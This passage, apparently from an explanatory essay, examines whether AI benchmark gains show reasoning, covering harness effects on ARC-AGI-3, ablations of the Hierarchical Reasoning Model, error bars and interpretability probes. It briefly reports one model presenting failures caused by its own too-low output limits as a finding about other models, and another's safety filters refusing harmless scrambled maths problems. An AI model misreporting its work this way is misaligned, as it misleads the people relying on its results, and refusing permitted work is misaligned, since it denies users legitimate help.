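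The researchers conclude that the reasoning of current models is often overfitted to standard text. But disguising a problem by scattering its letters makes it especially hard to read for a model that processes text in larger fragments. If the model cannot recover the original problem, a score of zero does not measure its mathematical ability. A tester should therefore compare accuracy only on problems whose original text the model can write out.

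Length limits may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers allowed 32,000 tokens and counted an answer that reached the limit as wrong. On one disguise, Nemotron-7B scored 0% while writing an average of 27,000 tokens, which suggests that the limit cut off many of its answers. A higher limit might not have helped, since the researchers found that some models got stuck in unproductive loops.

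In a separate experiment, the researchers put several ordinary, undisguised problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. Some of the models were also measured internally, and they still gave between 10% and 16.5% of their attention (the weight a model places on earlier text) to the finished problems. The researchers believe that this interferes with the current problem. The accuracy results show that earlier work can harm later work, but the attention measurements do not establish how. Removing the earlier problems and solutions from the model's input before the last problem would show whether accuracy recovers.

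Claude's refusals need to be treated separately from its wrong answers. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its restrictions. A refusal counts against a model's usefulness, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model can reason. A tester can still set bounds on how many problems the model could solve. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a model solves 45, gets 5 wrong and refuses 50. If it had attempted them all, it would have solved between 45 and 95. The tester can't assume that its 90% accuracy on the problems it attempted would hold for the rest, because it may have refused the harder ones.

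### A diagnostic table

Each explanation of a drop predicts something different about what will bring the score back up. The table lists the main explanations with a test for each.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | The system does well only on published problems | Write new problems of equal difficulty in the usual style. The score should stay low. Models trained before the originals appeared should do equally well on both sets |
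| Dependence on wording | Answers change when only names or format change | Keep the numbers and required steps the same, and try several wordings of both old and new problems |
| Execution slips | The method is right but one step is wrong, and longer solutions fail more often | Let a computer do the calculations, or ask for single steps from correct positions |
| Length limits | Answers stop at the limit | Raise the limit, or accept a shorter form of answer, such as a program |
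| Refusals | The system makes no attempt | Count refusals separately, and put harmless text in the same format to see if the format triggers them |
| Harder or broken items | People, scripts or strong models also do worse | Run a solver on every item, have people attempt them, and check for other defensible answers |

A sensible first step is to read the failed answers, because refusals and cut-off answers are easy to spot. Next, the tester can look for broken items, which could distort every later comparison. Causes can occur together. For example, a renamed planning problem may lead a model to write more, which makes it more likely to reach its output limit. Changing one condition at a time is therefore safer than attributing the whole drop to the first cause found.

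Memorisation and dependence on wording are easy to confuse because both lower the score on a reworded version of a published problem. A tester can distinguish them by using both published and new problems, each in the usual wording and in an unusual one. A system that has memorised answers should do well only on published problems, and probably best in their usual wording. A system that depends on wording should do well in the usual wording and badly in the unusual one, whether the problems are published or new.

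None of the causes in the table shows whether a system reasons, because a good reasoner can slip, run out of space or refuse, and so can an imitator. A drop is stronger evidence of imitation if it persists after the tester has controlled for these causes and the wrong answers follow the old procedure. In the key-and-door game, this would mean that a network can read the new rule and carry out routes of the required length, but still takes red keys to red doors.

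### Why a stable score does not prove reasoning

A correct script is stable throughout its domain. For example, a program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the Apple study, this program's accuracy would not collapse, but the program can't do anything else.

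A model's score can also stay stable because of the harness. If a harness ran one of the Python scripts that reverse Golikov and colleagues' disguises before passing each problem to a model, the drop would disappear without any change in the model's reasoning ability.

LAMA poses a harder problem for testers because its performance is stable under more changes than renaming. It reads the actions and their effects from its input, so it can also plan in a domain its programmers never saw, as long as the domain is described in PDDL. If GPT-5 solved PDDL problems with newly invented actions, it would still be doing something a hand-written program can do. To test for something LAMA can't do, testers could describe a new situation in ordinary language and leave the system to work out which actions are possible.

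## Deciding what caused a benchmark gain

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and less than two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95%. The newer model may reason better, but the harness had also changed, OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games, the runs may have used different amounts of computing, and a single run can score high by luck. To find out how much each factor contributed, a tester has to vary it while holding the others constant.

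### Changing only the harness

A language model has access only to what the harness sends it with each request. In July, ARC Prize's harness sent back the past moves with brief notes, but discarded the private reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out the game again at every move.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together. Testing each setting alone would show whether one of them produced most of the gain.

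ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
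| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's, are the best score for each harness and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. Extra spending does not explain the gap, because the most expensive run with the provider's harness cost less ($23,457) than the cheapest run with the standard one ($26,098).

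The harness alone can't explain Astra's score, contrary to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3% on the public games. With the standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, compared with 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

The published scores aren't enough to divide the gain exactly between the model and the harness. If the standard harness stayed the same from July to September, changing the model added 55 points under it, and changing the harness then added another 37. But suppose GPT-5.6 would have scored 25% on the same games with the provider's harness. Then changing the harness first would add only 17 points, and changing the model would add 75. The split depends on the order because, in this example, Astra gains more from the provider's harness than GPT-5.6 does. A tester should therefore report the score for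 every combination of model and harness instead of giving each cause a percentage.

### Which harness is fair

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. In the table, the standard scores come from Faisal and the others from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Standard harness | Results page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

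The results page doesn't show which harness produced each score. Faisal attributes the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and the 97.5% for Gemini to a provider's harness. Fable's 97.72% almost certainly came from a provider's harness too, since its standard score is so much lower.

One argument for the standard harness is that it gives every model the same simple interface, so a difference between two models can't come from their developers' memory software. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. In favour of the provider's harness, OpenAI points out that it trains and sells its models with these features. Removing them tests a model in conditions it was not built for, and the effect varies between models, with Gemini losing 48 points and Fable 17.

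According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would exclude harnesses that developers made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

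This seems a sensible boundary for distinguishing reasoning from imitation. Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contains the rules of any game, so a gain from switching between them is quite unlike a gain from a hand-written route-finder. The provider's harness has one drawback as evidence, because testers can't read the hidden reasoning and so don't know everything the model carried from one move to the next.

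The title of The Decoder's article overstates the evidence. The article compares GPT-5.6's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private ones.

At launch, ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. It changed its reporting rules as these results came in and now accepts both harnesses. It has promised to label each result, but the results page does not yet do so. The same policy limits a run to $10,000, which all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded. Changing a rule after seeing scores invites suspicion. Publishing both scores is a good remedy, provided nobody combines results from different harnesses into one trend.

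### When hand-made tools get in the way

ARC Prize's account of the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition suggests that tools made for a benchmark can lower a score. Tufa Labs won the prize with a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays by writing and running Python. The team reported that hand-made tools made the model play worse. It credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model pictures of the board as well as text.

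The third-place agent could generate several candidate actions and use an "arbiter" to choose among them, but its best run had both features switched off.

ARC Prize gives no scores with and without the tools, so the evidence from these two teams is only suggestive. It fits the three-game harness experiment, where code that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote during play helped it so much on one game. A ready-made tool may commit a model to the tool author's idea of what matters in a game, whereas a model can adapt tools it writes itself. To test this, a team could run the same model with no tools, with ready-made tools, and with only the ability to write its own. The second-place agent would suit this experiment because its features can be switched off separately.

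### Taking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model apart

Testers can examine a system's internal components in a similar way. An ablation removes or replaces one component and measures how the score changes.

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights that scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. They attributed the score to HRM's brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. In August, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* checked the score and then tested that explanation.

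On 100 hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32%. The fall of 9 points might suggest overfitting, but with 400 public puzzles and 100 hidden ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 19 points. Nor had anyone matched the two sets for difficulty. The score was therefore broadly genuine, and the ablation asked where it came from:

- **The two modules.** The researchers replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system alone. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also does more computing per weight, which may explain part of the difference.
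- **The outer loop.** HRM feeds its answer back into itself and revises it. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- **Other puzzles.** HRM trained on 960 puzzles, including the worked examples (but not the answers) from the 400 on which it was tested. When the researchers trained it on those 400 alone, it still scored 31%.
- **Altered copies.** HRM also trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of each puzzle. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 versions, but 300 worked almost as well.

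HRM's loop mattered mostly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were limited to one pass at test time. Without this comparison, a reader could easily have attributed the loop's effect to extra computation on each puzzle at test time.

The architecture that gave HRM its name therefore contributed little. Each component's effect depends on what else is present, so the other components can't be assigned fixed shares of the 41 points. With a single pass, for example, HRM and the transformer performed equally well.

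ARC Prize also found that HRM cannot attempt a puzzle unless it saw that puzzle's identifying code during training. This limitation matters more than any of these numbers. At the test, HRM receives a grid and the code but no worked examples, so it must already have learned what the code stands for.

By the definition used here, the trained network is therefore not a general reasoner. The training procedure is closer to being one, because it extracts a rule from a few examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and stores it in the weights. In Chollet's terms, the network is a skill program, and any intelligence should be attributed to the process that generated it. It is still unclear how well that process works on one puzzle at a time, since learning from some of the 400 puzzles in the reduced training set could help with others. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle separately would give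 a score of about 21%, but did not run the experiment.

### Extra attempts and extra practice

HRM is also an example of how additional computing can raise a score. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the model as a guesser and increases the number and quality of its guesses by using altered training data, altered inputs and several trained versions of the network. HRM's accuracy on a set of very hard sudokus rose from 54.5% to 96.9%.

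More attempts can raise a score a lot when the system can recognise a correct answer, as it can with a sudoku. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A tester who finds such a gain should therefore give the older system as many attempts as the newer one, just as she would give a script more search.

The effect of training aimed at a benchmark is harder to isolate, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private items, and for outside submissions on ARC-AGI-3 it accepts a difference of up to 15 points. A larger difference could indicate that a system had memorised the public games. The comparison wouldn't detect practice on thousands of similar games, because that would raise both scores.

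ARC Prize also watches for the gap between public and semi-private scores to narrow over time, which could mean that the semi-private games have leaked. But the gap has to narrow anyway as both scores approach 100%. It isn't clear which score should be higher, because the policy describes the public games as harder, yet GPT-5.6 did better on them.

As another safeguard, the policy limits tests of commercial models to those from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers push developers towards models that are useful in general. This incentive is plausible, but a company can please its customers and still train on puzzle games.

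The developers could settle the matter themselves by taking one partly trained model and continuing to train two copies with the same amount of computing, including practice games for only one of them. The difference between the copies' scores on ARC-AGI-3 would measure the effect of the practice games. If the practised copy also did better on unfamiliar tasks of other kinds, it would have learned something more general than the format.

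### Ruling out chance

A tester should also check whether the apparent gain could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample of those it could have contained. If a system gets a share *s* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

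When two systems attempt the same items, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item. Suppose a tester runs an old and a new version of the key-and-door network on the same 400 levels.

| | New version solves | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 260 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 80 |

The old version solves 280 levels (70%) and the new one 300 (75%), a gain of 5 points. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the gain is

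√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.75 × 0.25/400) ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 11.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

To use the pairing, she gives each level a difference *d*, which is 1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old version does and 0 otherwise. The mean of *d* is 0.05. Its variance is the mean of *d*² minus the square of the mean, or 60/400 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard error is then

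√(0.1475/400) ≈ 1.9 points

The interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, which excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because mostly the same levels are hard for both versions. An unusually easy sample of levels would raise both scores and leave the difference about the same.

### Items that come in groups

This calculation assumes that the levels are independent. Suppose the 400 levels are really 100 mazes, each in four colour schemes, and each version solves a maze either in all four schemes or in none. The new version then solves 10 mazes that the old one failed, and fails 5 that the old one solved. The tester has only 100 independent observations rather than 400, so the interval widens to between −2.5 and 12.5 points.

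Real groups usually fall somewhere between complete agreement and independence. Miller's formula for paired differences covers every case:

SE = (1/*n*) × √[Σ_groups (Σ_items in group (*d* − mean of *d*))²]

The tester adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, but deviations that tend to be in the same direction accumulate and increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the one that ignored the grouping.

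The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game form a group too, since an agent that misunderstands the first level rarely gets far. The independent unit is therefore the game, and the semi-private set has only 55 games. We can bound the uncertainty without per-game scores, because scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m* have a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*). Ignoring the pairing, Fable 5.2's lead of 10.9 points over GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard harness has a margin of error of up to 16 points, so chance could explain it. By the same method, the 35.9-point gap between the two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort has a margin of up to 13 points, so chance is not a credible explanation.

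A game-by-game comparison would probably give much narrower margins. GPT-6.2 leads Fable by 2.28 points on the results page, and one game is worth 1.8 points.

### Repeated runs and the best of many

ARC Prize publishes single runs, but a language model may solve an item on one attempt and fail on the next. If a tester runs each item *K* times and averages the results, the variance of the overall score is

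(*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

where *V* is the variance in difficulty between items and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same item. Repetition reduces only *W*. In Miller's example, the success rates of the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V* equal to 1/12 and *W* equal to 1/6. A second attempt cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. To go further, the tester needs more items.

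Setting the temperature to zero makes every attempt the same, but it doesn't make the score more precise. In Miller's example, each item's success rate would become 0 or 1. *W* would disappear and *V* would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run would stay the same. Changing the temperature would also change the system being tested.

Reporting only the best of several runs is misleading. Suppose a system solves each of 55 games with probability 0.5. Its average score is 50%, but the best of six runs will average about 58%. Choosing the better result for each game inflates the score even more. If the system replays each failed game once and keeps the successes, its average rises to 75%. Zeng and colleagues did a milder version of this when they reran their lowest-scoring public games.

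Astra's 99.9% is also the best of six runs, but the six averaged 98.3%, so choosing the best run can account for only a point or two. When this kind of selection might matter more, a tester can choose the best setting on one set of items and report its score on another, or give the baseline the same number of tries.

### What the score is evidence of

Even a real gain that comes from the model can be a gain in something other than reasoning. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those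 definitions were contested. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues recommend stating what does not count as the ability being tested. For example, repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They also recommend separately measuring side skills, such as formatting answers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular answer format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

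The dispute over harnesses is partly of this kind. The standard harness measures only learning if learning a new game includes deciding what to write down before the model's reasoning disappears. Otherwise, it measures note-taking as well. A tester could separate the two by telling the model the rules of each game at the start. If its score still fell sharply under the standard harness, the model would be having trouble keeping track of the game, not learning it.

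Researchers can also compare scores across benchmarks. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate more with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) than with scores on tests of something else, such as factual recall (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two checks to 56 benchmarks.

Benchmark comparisons are easy to misinterpret when test conditions differ. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-5.6 scores 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 to Sonnet's 72.44%. This reversal doesn't prove that the two benchmarks measure different abilities, because GPT-5.6's ARC-AGI-3 score came from a harness that discarded its reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't state on the page how it tested Sonnet.

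### Whether the gain carries over to real work

A gain caused by better reasoning should also appear on tasks that look nothing like the benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so testers usually have to find such tasks outside existing benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. In the first round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because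 the models may have met the easier requirements.

Astra's mistakes include one that this kind of analysis should prevent. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the second round, which included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

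Models that tie on benchmarks evidently don't always perform equally well on work tasks. Fable also led under the standard harness, but one pair of models can't establish that this harness is a better predictor of performance at work. The sample is also small, at 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 17-point lead would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

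These results are evidence against the claim that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflect an ability to do whatever a person can. They are weaker evidence that the scores came from practice on games, because office work also needs taste, knowledge of the organisation and a sense of what readers want. A model could reason well about unfamiliar rules and still produce a cluttered chart. Success at a real task also doesn't have to involve general reasoning. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, but a plotting script can also draw standard charts.

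The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields from architecture to audio. It measures how often human judges rate an AI agent's result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

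A rise this large on varied paid work is hard to attribute to practice on one kind of puzzle. But we can't tell from it how much the models improved, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software. Running the best agent of October 2025 with that software on the same projects would show how much of the rise the software could produce by itself.

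## Finding out which procedure the system uses

Showing that a gain came from the model does not show how the model gets its answers. Testers can investigate this by examining the network's internal calculations or reading the programs a system writes while it works on a task.

### How language models do arithmetic

A network can answer "226 − 68 =" correctly by recalling a stored answer or by subtracting digit by digit, as children learn to. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models used neither method to do arithmetic.

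The researchers first located the parts of each network that matter, using a technique called activation patching:

1. They ran the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the activations, which are the numbers that each part of the network computes.
2. They ran the model on 226 − 68, but replaced the activations of one part with the saved ones.
3. They measured how the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, changed.

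If *P* is a probability before the replacement and *P′* the probability after it, the effect is

½ × [(*P′*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P′*(158)) / *P′*(158)]

For example, if the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is ½ × (4 + 1), or 2.5. A large effect means the model relies on that part.

In Llama 3 8B, a few components copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where later layers build up the answer. To check that they had found everything important, researchers replaced the activations of all other components with averages. The remaining components preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score given to the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

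Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180. Suppose that a second responds to results ending in 8, and a third to results between 140 and 165. None of them can do the subtraction alone, but 158 is the only result that all three respond to.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these, then switched some off to see whether the model depended on them. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally cut it less on problems that did not fit. The researchers call the model's method a "bag of heuristics". Each rule covers many problems, so the method isn't memorisation, but it isn't the textbook procedure either.

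This finding has limits. The researchers chose the patterns by eye, and they counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. Llama 3 8B also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

More importantly, the experiment covers only sums that a model answers immediately. In a long problem, a model could reason its way to the right steps and still use heuristics for each sum, much as a person remembers 7 × 8. The heuristics may help explain why changing the numbers in the GSM8K experiments lowered models' accuracy more than changing the names did, but they don't show that the models chose their steps by imitation.

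### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Patching shows what a network uses for a task that it can already do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether what a network has learned carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, before Newton explained them with a law of force.

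Their method, the inductive bias probe, relies on the fact that a few examples never fully determine a rule. How a network fills the gaps therefore reveals something about its assumptions. The researchers choose a description of the domain, such as the arrangement of tiles in the board game Othello, and call each arrangement a state. They make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, train a separate copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. When the answers are yes or no, they calculate two measures:

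- **Respecting state:** how consistently the copies give the same prediction for two inputs with the same state.
- **Distinguishing state:** how consistently they avoid giving the same prediction for two inputs with different states.

A network needs to do well on both measures, because one that gives every input the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

In Othello, the transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures, where 1 is perfect. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it was trained only to predict moves.

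However, the probe can miss useful knowledge. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, better overall than the Othello-trained network. Yet when both networks learned to judge which colour had more tiles, the Othello-trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. The Othello-trained network had evidently learned something about the board that the probe did not detect.

For the orbits, the researchers also trained the network to predict the force on a planet. They used a formula-searching program to find a law that fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m₁m₂*/*r*², where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. All five were wrong, and three did not include distance. As a control, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true state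 of each system, and the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

This is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law for the new task. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, because a formula search will return a formula even when the predictions are merely poor, and that formula can change from sample to sample.

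The researchers also ran a small test of three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's position at 450 times and an "outcome" for 10 of them, without being told that the outcomes were forces. Most of their predictions for the other times were poor. In the example prompt, multiplying either of the first two outcomes by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, so a solver who tried an inverse-square law would need only that constant. Models like these can state Newton's law on request, so the test measured whether they would use it without being prompted to. All three models are now old, and repeating the test on current ones would cost little.

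### A reply from 2026

The transformer's failure may have had more to do with its design than with transformers in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Its map of space was still rough at the end of training, and a network needs a good measure of distance to calculate a force that depends on distance.

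Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable. They then used linear probes, which test whether a simple weighted sum of a network's activations gives a particular quantity. The result depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions | Fit for force (*R*²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
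|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have, while the network given two seems to calculate a force, as Newton would. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so a tester who chose between them by score would pick the one that relied less on the physical law.

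A probe shows that a quantity is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. In this case, it probably does use the force. When the time step is short, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions can hardly make an accurate prediction without computing the acceleration. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would predict better outside its training data than one without it. Testers could check this by running both networks on orbits much larger than any they were trained on.

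Both kinds of probe can only test procedures that the researcher has already thought of, and both require access to the network. Vafa and colleagues could not retrain the three commercial models, and outsiders cannot examine GPT-6 Astra's weights. Testers of such systems have to rely mostly on what the systems write.

### Why a written trace is weak evidence

A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as any other text, so that reasoning may not describe the procedure that produced the answer. A model that has read many textbooks could describe subtraction digit by digit and still get 158 from a bag of heuristics. When the small transformers solved mazes after training on mismatched A* traces, the traces they wrote clearly did not explain their answers.

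Newer models show similar gaps. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studies a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next over 100 plays of ARC-AGI-3's public games. It describes good inquiry as proposing a rule, working out what the rule predicts and testing the prediction. The model stated rules but skipped the test. A reader who saw only the stated rules might have assumed the model had checked them.

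Even a correct program may not be the procedure that a system follows. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program representing the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, then uses it to plan. When the researchers removed the planning component, the program still passed all 252 checks of its predictions at the start of one level. But the agent worked out its routes by hand instead of using the program, and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

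To find out whether a model relies on a written step, testers can change the step and let the model continue. If the trace says that red keys open blue doors and the testers change "blue" to "green", the route should change too. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that sentence. The altered step should be consistent with the prompt and the earlier steps, because otherwise the model may correct it.

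Code that a computer runs is better evidence. If a program chooses the moves, the program is the procedure, and testers can read it, run it again and change it.

### Programs that Astra wrote during play

ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness by Fox and colleagues that lets a model run its own code. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a route-finder, maze_solver.py. It then added combat rules in combat_solver.py and, after that, a model of the patrols in patrol_solver.py. Another of its programs, sync_state.py, compared predictions with what happened in the game, which is the kind of check the Qwen model skipped.

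These programs show how Astra can play with code tools, but not how it reached 99.9% on the semi-private games, which it did in a different harness. In games without code tools, ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. These notes are specific, but they have the same weakness as any other trace.

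Agents for the grid puzzles also write programs for individual tasks. Chollet and colleagues call the method a refinement loop. The system proposes a program, tests it on the examples and improves it. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system, discussed earlier, works this way. The program can be a set of English instructions instead of code. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one system that evolves instructions in English and scores 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and another that writes code and scores 26.0%. English instructions are harder to use as evidence, because a model has to interpret them and may not follow them.

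Several programs can fit the same examples, just as several rules could in MatheMagic. Chollet warned in 2019 that even choosing the simplest program that fits would probably not be enough.

ARC Prize's (2025) claim that "refinement is intelligence" seems too strong, since AlexNot also refines its programs, within a search that people wrote. To credit a system with a program, testers need to know where the program's parts came from.

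### Agents that write scripts for a competition

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) shows in more detail how systems write scripts. Tsinghua University holds an annual contest in which people write programs to play a new game. The researchers collected 12 of these games and 1,920 of the contestants' programs, then had AI agents enter the same contests.

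The agents received the rules, a leaderboard and the source code of the human program ranked 40th. They could test their programs against 128 opponents of their choice, watch replays, and request up to 16 evaluations against all the human programs. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the finished program played without help from the model.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that ranked first in six of the 12 games. None of the seven models tested came first in the other six, which mostly had longer rules. Opus used a different harness from the other models, so the comparison is not exact.

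In a game called Dorado, players mine gold, recruit heroes and attack each other's bases. The model GLM-5.3 started at rank 41 and found from replays that its program was still counting dead miners. Fixing this and spreading the miners out better helped raise the program to rank 14. Putting upgrades into two core heroes took it to rank 3. Two other ideas dropped it to ranks 46 and 43, so GLM-5.3 went back to its best version. A later change to the program's counterattacks took it to rank 2.

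Yang and colleagues also replaced the detailed replays with a report of only whether each match was a win. GLM-5.3's rank then fell from 1 to 11 in one game, from 9 to 22 in another and from 15 to 23 in a third. Its programs evidently depended on what it learned from the matches as well as what it had learned in training.

The finished programs look much like scripted baselines. On average, 79% of their decision code is fixed rules and hand-weighted scores, and another 13% is standard graph search. Only seven of the 84 programs use more than a tenth of their code to look ahead.

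The rankings probably overstate how well the programs would do in a live contest. Each result is the best of up to 17 evaluations, counting the starting program, and the human-written programs could not adapt to the new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance against unseen opponents.

### Who wrote the procedure, and when

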